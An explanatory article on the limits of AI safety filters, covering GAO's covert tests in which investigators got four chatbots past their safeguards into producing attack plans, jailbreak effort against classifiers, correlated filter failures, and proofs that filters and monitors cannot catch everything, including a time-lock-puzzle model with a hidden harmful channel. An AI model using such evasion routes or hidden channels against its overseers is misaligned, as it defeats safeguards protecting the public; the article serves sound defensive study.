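Counting successes per query can make a system look safer than it is. Testers made about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found in Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. But four of those vulnerabilities were jailbreaks that worked on all eight test questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. For a company worried about a determined attacker, the hours of skilled work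 needed to find a reusable jailbreak are more informative than the share of queries that get through.

### The US government's covert tests

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms. They chose two scenarios, an attack intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and concealed which product gave which result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, describes the results.

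*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a business consultant's commentary on the full report, describes more of the procedure. The investigators used individual accounts and personas with little knowledge of AI. They began with prompts from published sources, including the US standards agency NIST and academic studies. All four platforms resisted these prompts, and the investigators then improvised. They planned to stop a test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

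All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted at some point in every test, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them each time with common techniques. GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged it sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls. Investigators did not carry out any part of an attack, and according to Brinsa, GAO acknowledged that it could not verify every step.

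GAO notes that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This kind of harm is hard for a filter to catch because many of the pieces are available elsewhere and have innocent uses.

The companies generally replied that they were improving their safeguards. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. OpenAI, by Brinsa's account, reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1 percent, yet GAO judged that every platform had given its investigators enough to plan an attack, so a conversation as a whole can be harmful even when few of its responses are judged bad.

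Four tests are too few to show how often such an attempt would succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment only once with each platform. If an investigator had an even chance of succeeding each time, four successes in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time. The tests also can't be used to rank the products, because GAO withheld their names and tested each platform on only one scenario.

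The tests also treated each platform as a whole, so they do not show how much of the resistance came from filters and how much from the model's training to refuse. They also do not show how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked. According to ABC News, all four companies have changed their models and safeguards since the tests, so the results may not describe the products now in use. Still, one success on each product is enough to establish that people using ordinary accounts and familiar methods could get past the safeguards of four leading products in 2026.

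### Certificates for a region of possible inputs

Testing finds only the failures that testers happen to produce. Kezins and colleagues tried to replace attack success rates with formal certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a classifier will flag everything in a defined region. The region is hard to define because nobody can list every harmful sentence, and a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

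The researchers avoided working with sentences directly. Just before a classifier gives its verdict, it represents the whole text as one list of numbers, $x$. It then calculates a logit, $z=W^\top x+b$, and a score in the same way as Anthropic's probe. The researchers passed 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records through each classifier, collected the resulting lists and drew a box around them. Each number $x_i$ in a list has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ inside the box. If $w_i$ is the weight that the classifier gives to that number, the lowest logit anywhere in the box is

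$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

A higher logit always means a higher score, so checking this one point is enough for the whole box. Suppose a box has two numbers, the first between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4, with weights of 2 and −1 and $b=0$. The lowest logit is $2\times1-1\times4=-2$, which gives a score of about 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the box gets no certificate because the classifier would pass at least one point inside it. If the second number could not exceed 1, the lowest logit would be 1 and the score about 0.73, so the classifier would flag everything in the box.

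None of the classifiers received a certificate at either threshold, even when the researchers rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly or used several smaller boxes around clusters of records.

A failed box does not by itself prove that a harmful sentence can get through, because some points in the box may not correspond to any text, and the researchers could not convert the failing points back into words. They did find real failures when they scored the original records, some of which received the very low scores described earlier. These failures make the formal result less surprising. The single box encloses all 10,000 records, so it must fail if the classifier passes even one of them. In that case, running the records through the classifier would have revealed the same weakness.

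Kezins and colleagues also tried a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They modelled the harmful records as one or more bell-shaped clouds and calculated how much of each cloud the classifier would flag. For one cloud, the share is

$$P=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}-\mu}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, and the logarithm converts it into a logit. The cloud's logits have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of $s$. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the logits average 1 with a spread of 2, a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 69 percent of the cloud.

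At the balanced thresholds, the calculation gave 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. At the lower thresholds, GPT-2 rose to 98 percent and BERT to 100 percent. But at those thresholds GPT-2 also flagged 83 of 100 harmless records and BERT flagged 59. BERT could be certified at 100 percent only at a threshold that made it nearly useless as a filter.

The percentages also depend on how well the clouds describe the records. Llama did best in the ordinary test, but its certified share, 80 percent, was lower than GPT-2's. This may be partly because its cloud described the data poorly. Llama represents each text with so many numbers that the researchers had to use a simpler cloud, which ignored how those numbers vary together.

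The method covers only a classifier's last step and only the kinds of harm in the sample. This study's sample covered only toxicity, and none of its three classifiers was a commercial product. For now, such certificates can't replace attack tests. Separate theoretical work examines what any filter could achieve, however well built.

### What a second filter adds

Since one filter will always miss something, product teams often add another. Suppose each of two filters misses 10 percent of harmful exchanges, and the product blocks an exchange if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, the two together will miss only 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

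Similar filters are unlikely to fail independently. They may share training examples or a base language model, and they may follow policies that omit the same danger. A common-cause failure is one weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. It can be as simple as a software fault that switches off all the filters.

Suppose now that 30 percent of each filter's misses come from a cause that defeats both. Then 3 percent of harmful exchanges pass both filters for that reason. Each filter misses another 7 percent for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide about 0.5 percent of the time. The pair therefore misses about 3.5 percent:

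$$0.03+0.07^2=0.0349$$

Adding more filters of the same kind soon stops helping. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real filters.

| Number of filters | Harm missed if errors are independent | Harm missed if 30% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.002% |

Because the filters share a weakness, their combined failure rate cannot fall below 3 percent, no matter how many similar filters are added. An attacker can search for inputs that exploit this weakness, so two filters that rarely fail together on ordinary traffic may do so much more often under attack.

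False positives add up when either filter can block an exchange. If each filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless exchanges, the pharmacy could have nearly 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 500. If the filters' errors were independent, requiring both to agree before blocking would reduce the false alarms to two or three a day, but the pair would then miss 19 percent of the harm instead of 1 percent. Filters often share false positives too, since a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose may look suspicious to both.

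A second filter therefore helps more the more its errors differ from the first filter's. Cunningham and colleagues examined this with three classifiers for weapons-related exchanges: the probe, which reads the main model's activations, and two external classifiers of different sizes, which read the text. They compared how each pair ranked a collection of attacks from most to least suspicious. The two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger external classifier's.

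Averaging the scores of the two external classifiers let through somewhat fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining the probe with the larger external classifier let through far fewer, and used less compute than running both external classifiers. Giving the two scores equal weight worked nearly as well as the best weighting the team found.

This is good evidence that the kind of layer matters, though it comes from one company and one subject. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it used to measure the results, so all the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The probe and its partner are also not fully independent, because the probe learned from the same exchanges as the external classifiers, with labels from another Anthropic classifier. If those exchanges omitted a type of attack, every filter trained on them could miss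 it.

A second text classifier trained on similar examples may therefore give the pharmacy little except delay and more false alarms. Before paying for one, the pharmacy could run both filters on 1,000 harmful examples and count how many get past both. If each filter misses 100, about 10 would get past both with independent errors, and about 35 with the illustrative shared weakness. A count near 100 would mean the second filter catches almost nothing the first misses. In that case, the pharmacy would gain more from a check that uses different information, such as one that compares the dose in a reply with the official leaflet.

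## Failures that look acceptable in a single reply

A filter can classify the text of a reply correctly and still miss harm that depends on facts outside the reply. The reply may be false, belong to a biased pattern of decisions, reach the wrong person, or become dangerous only when someone combines it with an earlier reply.

Burt and colleagues argue against relying on filters largely because filters miss failures that look acceptable in a single reply. A filter that runs on every exchange has to be fast and cheap to run, they argue, so it looks for broad categories such as threats and hate speech. But legal risk usually depends on context. A company may be liable for a chatbot's misleading advice much as it would be for an employee's, and for a decision that is biased in effect even if nobody intended it. The three sell AI compliance services, and they offer examples but no measurements.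 They also describe filters as relying largely on methods like word filtering, though most production systems use more capable trained classifiers. Even a better classifier has difficulty judging context if it reads only the reply.

### False answers in ordinary language

"You can register until 26 October" reads the same whether it is true or false. A filter would need the current election rules for the voter's address to tell which it is. In the United States, these rules vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out.

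Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI products on voters' questions before the November 2026 midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day.

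Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer and web versions and found similar answers. If Anthropic is right, the test overstates the errors people saw on Claude's website. The result would still matter to a company like the pharmacy, which builds its product on a developer interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

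According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. OpenAI announced on 20 October that the change was live, so the October test may include answers from before and after it. An earlier study, States United's *AI and Elections*, collected 899 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI in two rounds and found that the platforms were inconsistent in where they sent voters for election information. Given this inconsistency, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will also be correct.

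A false answer can also cost the company money. Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), booked flights in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

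The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. The tribunal did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract, but the damages cost the airline about as much as if it had. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

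Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. The chatbot's reply was polite and clear, and it contained nothing that a filter for offensive or dangerous content is designed to block.

### Unfairness across many decisions

Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to sort job applications and write to the applicants. The assistant advances 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. Every letter is courteous, and every rejection gives a plausible reason. The ratio of the two selection rates is

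$$\frac{40/100}{60/100}=0.67$$

US employers have long compared this ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group, whether or not the employer intended it. The assistant would have had to advance 48 applicants from the second group to reach four-fifths.

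The ratio is only a warning sign. If every applicant had the same 50 percent chance of advancing, a gap of 20 or more between two groups of 100 would arise by luck about 0.6 percent of the time. With 10 applicants in each group, advancing six from one and four from the other gives the same ratio, but a gap at least that large would arise by luck about half the time. Even a gap too large to attribute to luck could have a legitimate cause, such as a difference in a qualification the job really requires.

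A filter reading one letter has no access to the other 199 outcomes and usually none to the applicant's group. The employer may have removed the group information to prevent bias, which also makes bias harder to measure. To measure it, the employer has to record the outcomes by group and count them. Checking the letters with a more capable language model would not remove that need.

On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards that contain the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the commission had discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. Employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices with a discriminatory effect, so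 they still have reason to do the four-fifths calculation.

### The right information for the wrong person

A pharmacy's AI assistant can helpfully tell a patient, "Your sertraline is ready to collect," but sending the same message to her employer would reveal that she takes an antidepressant. A filter that checks only the reply's text can't catch this error because it has no information about who will read the message or whether that person is allowed to see it.

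Finance has a similar problem with business secrets. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) proposes a list of content risks for financial companies and counts it as misconduct to tell one market participant about another's activities. Its example is someone asking what a rival firm has been enquiring about that day. An employee of the rival firm might have good reasons to ask the same question.

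Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because a text classifier gives a correct reply and a misdirected one the same score if their wording is identical. Suppose 20,000 of the pharmacy's daily replies mention a customer's name and medicine, and five go to the wrong person. A filter that flags every such reply will catch all five, along with 19,995 correct ones. If the pharmacy exempts order enquiries, the filter will miss all five.

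The pharmacy could instead compare the customer number on the order with that of the person who signed in. This ordinary software check needs no AI, but it depends on a reliable sign-in. It would also block a son collecting his mother's prescription unless the pharmacy had recorded her permission. The pharmacy can also prevent the mistake earlier by restricting which records the assistant's tools may open.

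### Harm spread over several replies

A customer asks one morning how to take 500-milligram paracetamol tablets, and the assistant gives the dose on the packet, up to two tablets four times a day. That evening, in a new conversation, she asks about a cold remedy that contains 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol per sachet. The assistant again gives the packet dose, one sachet up to four times a day. If she follows both answers, she could take 8 grams of paracetamol in a day, twice the usual adult limit.

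A careful reply would warn the user about other medicines that contain paracetamol. But a filter looking for incorrect doses would find none in either conversation, because each contains only half of the advice. An agent can create the same problem through a series of actions that are each permitted.

Earlier messages can also change what a reply means. In a separate test, NPR asked five chatbots about New York elections while posing as three different voters. Bot Mutiny reports that all five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, all except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates who matched their stated views. Such a list is ordinary political information on its own, but it works as a recommendation when it follows a request for voting advice and a refusal. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group said the research team calls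 these answers "leaky refusals".

Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in NPR's prompts. OpenAI objected that NPR designed the experiment to elicit a particular response and that it did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. NPR used too few prompts to show how often real voters get such lists. In Anthropic's own sample from a week in September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude. That figure does not measure how reliably Claude refuses such requests.

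### Checking a reply against its documents

A company can narrow some of these gaps by giving its filters more information. For example, a grounding check compares a reply with the documents the product retrieved to answer the question. If Air Canada's chatbot had retrieved the policy page it linked to, such a check could have found that the reply contradicted the page.

Simple checks compare wording and can miss a false statement that paraphrases its source. Other checks compare several answers generated by the model, which costs more. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a cheaper method that also works with closed models. Earlier probes had to read the activations of the model that wrote the reply, which most deployers cannot get. The new method gives the documents, question and reply to a second model, called the observer, and reads the observer's activations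 instead. The pharmacy could therefore use it without its provider's help.

The observer processes the text once and writes nothing. The probe averages the activations from one of the observer's middle layers over the reply, then turns the average into a score:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t,\qquad p=\sigma(w^\top\bar h+b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ of the reply, $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $p$ is the score. The weights $w$, the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ work as in Anthropic's probe.

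Rathmayr and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unsupported reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In all four models they tried, asking the observer directly for its verdict gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than using the probe. They also limited how closely the probe could fit its training examples, which, together with their other design choices, reduced the drop in AUROC between training and test data to about 0.01, compared with 0.087 to 0.202 before. This is encouraging, but a deployer's own documents may differ from both the training and test data.

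*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that uses a grounding check to flag unsupported answers and then tries to correct them. The check missed 203 answers that human reviewers had marked as containing unsupported claims, so the system never tried to repair those. Among the flagged answers in the repair test, 80.8 percent contained such claims.

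That precision is high partly because unsupported answers were common, at 34.9 percent of the test set. If the answers in the repair test are typical of everything the detector flagged, it flagged unsupported answers about 7.8 times as often as supported ones. The precision formula from the previous section then gives these estimates for other base rates:

| Share of all answers that are unsupported | Share of flags that are correct |
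|---|---|
| 34.9%, as in the test set | 80.8% |
| 13.9%, the error rate in the voting test | about 56% |
| 5% | about 29% |
| 1% | about 7% |

These estimates assume that the detector's error rates stay the same on new material, which a single benchmark cannot establish. Still, false answers are much more common than requests for help with weapons, so even a mediocre detector can produce flags worth reading. Repairs are harder to assess because the study used automatic judges to measure how many unsupported claims remained, and the judges often disagreed with one another.

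A grounding check also compares the reply only with the documents it is given. If the product retrieves last year's voting rules, a reply that repeats last year's deadline will pass. A leaflet may support a dose that is correct for most adults but dangerous for a customer with kidney disease. The pharmacy would need to give the check up-to-date documents and the relevant part of the customer's medical record, and even then the check might not detect that the reply had left out a warning.

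### Filters built for one field

A filter trained on a profession's rules can catch violations that a general filter has no category for. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* compares the categories of three families of existing filters with its own 14. Most of the existing categories fall under just one of the 14, "social media headline risk", which covers subjects such as violence and self-harm. Several of the paper's financial categories have no match in the existing filters.

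They then tested the filters on 10,400 prompts and 7,340 replies from exercises in which people tried to make financial AI products misbehave, and concluded that general filters leave a safety gap. They also tested the filters on 649 normal business questions, none of which should have been flagged. This is a useful check for over-blocking, but a filter that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of nearly 0.5 percent, enough for false alarms to far outnumber the pharmacy's few real problems.

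*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares filters on requests that break written financial policies. On one set of policies, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had an average F1 score of 68.4, the first version of Llama Guard scored 28.7 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0. Azure caught none of the forbidden requests, which is less surprising given that its standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. These results support the complaint that filters catch general categories but miss breaches of specific policies, though Bedrock's score shows that this varies a good deal between products.

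*ExpGuard* (2026) presents a filter trained for finance, medicine and law, designed to catch harmful requests that general filters miss because the requests use technical vocabulary. Its designers report that it resists such requests better than leading filters and remains competitive on general safety tests. Such a filter could help the pharmacy recognise a dangerous question phrased in clinical terms.

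Even specialised training does not enable a filter to identify whose prescription a text refers to, and it may not be enough to determine which rules apply. The financial services study notes that one widely used benchmark accepts specialised advice if the reply includes a disclaimer. That may suit a general chatbot, but a bank giving the same advice could break industry rules. The study also acknowledges that its own categories cover only risks visible in the content, so they omit risks that arise from automated decisions, such as the hiring assistant's bias.

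### Reviewing whole conversations

A filter that reads a whole conversation can link a refusal to a later answer that undermines it. Anthropic's self-assessment method also reviews whole conversations, but its published results concern misuse. Readers can infer little from them about how well such a review would notice two honest answers that together lead to an overdose.

Reviewers also have to judge the conversation as a whole. A reviewer who grades each response separately and adds up the grades could miss a plan like those in the government's covert tests, even with the entire transcript.

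Even a good conversation review would miss the paracetamol problem, because the customer asked her two questions in separate conversations. The pharmacy could link them through her account, but it would then have to store and search more of her medical history, and this wouldn't help customers who ask without signing in. A review of hiring decisions also has to count how many people from each group advanced, because someone could read all 200 applicants' letters and find nothing wrong.

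## What has been proved about the limits of filtering

Every filter described so far makes mistakes, but testing them cannot show whether a better filter would make none. Computer scientists have studied this question with two kinds of proof. The first is about what any program can compute, even with unlimited time, and the second is about what a fast filter can compute when the model it guards has much more computing time.

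### When a perfect filter can exist

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) reduce filtering to three parts. The generator represents the language model. It takes a prompt and a seed, which fixes the model's random choices, and outputs a finite string of characters. The policy is the set of forbidden outputs. The guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. It corresponds to an exchange classifier and may itself be a language model.

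A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either half is easy without the other, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. If $u$ is the prompt, $w$ is an output that the generator can produce from it, and $B$ is the set of forbidden outputs, an exact guard $F$ always satisfies

$$F(u,w)=\begin{cases}1\ \text{(block)} & \text{if } w \text{ is in } B\\ 0\ \text{(pass)} & \text{if } w \text{ is not in } B\end{cases}$$

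A policy is decidable if some program can take any text and always finish with the right answer about whether the policy forbids it. The main theorem is that a generator that can produce every possible text has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

The first half of the proof shows that if the policy is decidable, the guard can be exact, because it can run the deciding program on each output and follow its answer.

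For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. The guard takes both a prompt and an output, so a program tries every combination of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator produces that text. The search could take billions of years, but it will end because the generator can produce every text. The program then gives the guard the text and the prompt it found, and the guard's verdict must be correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together therefore decide the policy, so if no program can decide the policy, no exact guard can exist.

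If a policy is undecidable, every guard also makes infinitely many errors. If a guard were wrong about only a finite number of outputs, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. By the same reasoning, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues prove that any guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

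### Banned phrases and running programs

Checking a text against a list of banned phrases is a decidable problem, because a program can read the text once, look for each phrase and stop. The pharmacy could therefore block exactly those replies that contain the name of a withdrawn medicine, but a reply could still describe the medicine in other words.

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor cannot exist.

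The same problem arises for a filter that checks code. For any program X, we can write a second program that runs X in isolation and then deletes the pharmacy's order records. The second program deletes the records only if X finishes. If a filter could recognise every record-deleting program, we could use it to tell whether X finishes, but Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to every policy that judges programs only by their actions, unless it forbids all programs or none. They adapt a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice about the results that programs return.

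A tester can sometimes confirm that a program is harmful by running it until it does harm. No similar test confirms every safe program, because a program that has done no harm so far may still do harm later. But if every program has to stop within a known number of steps, the policy becomes decidable, because the filter can run each program for that long and check whether it does harm.

A policy against false statements can also be undecidable, depending on which statements it covers. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that no program can correctly sort all statements of ordinary arithmetic into true and false, but a program can do so for statements that involve only addition.

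Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made a related argument in 2023. According to Amer and colleagues, Glukhov's team applied Rice's theorem to model outputs that describe programs, and concluded that no algorithm can always tell which of these outputs are permissible. This conclusion is half of the newer theorem, for one class of policies. Glukhov's team also examined harm that builds up over several permitted outputs, which the newer theorem does not cover.

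The proofs establish less about advice to people, which makes up most of the pharmacy's replies. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can always recognise messages that lead to a harmful act, but the proof requires a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People do not behave that way, and Amer and colleagues say the result is not a theorem about persuasion. The proof therefore does not show that a filter for wrong doses must fail.

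### Why a monitor can succeed where a filter cannot

A filter that reads a program before it runs has to predict the program's behaviour, whereas a monitor that can stop the running program before each action only has to recognise the next action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every action that falls under a specified ban, and never stop a program that has not attempted one, provided that the monitor sees every action and can stop each one.

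The pharmacy could use such a monitor to block refunds above $100 by checking the amount in each payment request. The monitor would not need to interpret the e-mail that led the model to request the payment, so a prompt injection in that e-mail could not get a larger refund approved. Permission systems for agents apply the same idea.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor watches every tool the assistant can use to pay customers. The ban must also be defined in terms the monitor can check. For example, the monitor can enforce "Never pay a refund that the pharmacy does not owe" only after someone defines "owe" in terms of records, such as a returned order with no earlier refund.

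A monitor has no such advantage over a filter when the forbidden act is delivering a certain kind of text. Saving a file is an ordinary action, and the only danger may be the program it contains. To decide whether to allow the save, the monitor would have to assess that program before it runs, just as a filter would. The monitor could still stop the harm later if it also watched the computer that runs the file.

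### What the decidability theorem leaves open

Real models have a maximum output length, so they cannot produce every possible text and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Their possible outputs are finite in number, so an exact guard exists in principle, such as a complete list of the forbidden outputs.

That list would be too long for anyone to write out. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5000}$ possible replies of exactly 1,000 tokens. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce the exact guard for that limit. Their proof does not show that an exact guard for a particular product would be impossible or even expensive to build.

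The theorem also sets no minimum average error, because even infinitely many errors can all fall on texts that customers almost never see. Suppose the pharmacy could list the replies that make up 99.9 percent of its traffic and label each one correctly. A guard that passed the permitted replies on the list and blocked everything else would never pass a forbidden reply, and would wrongly block less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, although no general method can construct it.

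Buyers of filters face a related limit. If a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no single algorithm can tell, for every possible guard, from its code whether it blocks all of them. Engineers can still prove that particular guards do, and the simplest example is a guard that blocks everything.

Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that extra blocking is always safe. If the pharmacy's filter stops every message about fatal doses, it may also stop the advice to call a poison centre. This is an argument about priorities and does not follow from the theorem, which is about the number of blocked texts, not their value. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state which errors are acceptable and how often, which also matters for legal duties.

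### The expected loss under attack

Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss from attackers, which holds however low the guard's average error is:

$$\text{expected loss per use}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that a use comes from an attacker, $\sigma$ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the smallest loss such an output causes. The bound assumes that no use produces a negative loss, so gains elsewhere cannot cancel the damage.

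Suppose one in 1,000 of the pharmacy's exchanges is an attempt to obtain a refund by fraud, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs at least $500. The expected loss is at least

$$0.001\times0.05\times\$500=\$0.025$$

per exchange, or $2,500 a day over 100,000 exchanges. Successful attacks would make up only one exchange in 20,000, so a test on ordinary traffic could easily miss them.

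A better filter lowers only $\sigma$. If the pharmacy capped refunds at $50 and each success then cost that amount, the bound would fall to $250 a day with the same filter. These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate $\sigma$, because it rises when attackers share a method that works.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

Even a decidable policy may take too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (ICLR 2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study an input filter that runs much faster than the model behind it. They consider this case because, they argue, a company with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead.

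Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it after a set amount of computation, but no sooner. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the version used here in 1996. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get a public number $n$. The key to the message is

$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where $r$ is a random number, $t$ sets the difficulty, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. A solver starts with $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder each time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help much. The sender knows the primes and can use a shortcut:

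$$e=2^t\bmod (p-1)(q-1),\qquad s=r^e\bmod n$$

For example, if $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, then $n=77$. The solver squares 2 ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides $2^{10}$, or 1,024, by $6\times10$, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately calculates $2^4=16$. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle. The locked request looks like random digits, and the attacker uses these digits as the random choices when generating an ordinary-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and practically cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it must block both kinds at nearly the same rate. On innocent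 prompts, the constructed model almost always behaves like the original.

The theorem applies only when the filter is much faster than the model. If the model needs about $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that need far fewer than $t^\varepsilon$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if $\varepsilon$ were one half and $t$ were a million, the filter would have to take far fewer than 1,000 steps. The theorem as stated does not cover a filter that always takes a tenth of the model's time.

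This theorem also does not rule out effective output filters. The constructed model writes its harmful answer in the usual way after solving the puzzle, so an output filter may recognise it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about outputs. For any model with enough variety in its outputs, they construct a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

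The measure of harm makes this theorem harder to apply. It represents what an output would do in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. In the proof, detecting harm requires solving a time-lock puzzle, which takes far longer than any efficient filter can run. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with less obvious cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. Such harm may be hard to spot, but the proof does not show that detecting it is as hard as solving a time-lock puzzle.

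Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts. They connect these to watermarks, hidden signals that identify text written by a model. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, then for some model an attacker can construct a harmful prompt that survives a filter limited to that kind of editing.

The researchers admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. One example doesn't show how often such weaknesses matter. Still, the pharmacy cannot inspect its provider's model, and the theorem means that a fast input filter could not guarantee protection if someone had deliberately built a hidden channel into that model.

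### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The puzzle is secure only if nobody can quickly factor $n$ or find another way to skip the squarings. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents found a cheaper way to factor the numbers behind older keys for RSA, a widely used encryption system. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure in November 2026. A factoring method that stayed fast as the numbers grew would undermine the theorem, but this one does not, because a puzzle's sender can choose larger primes.

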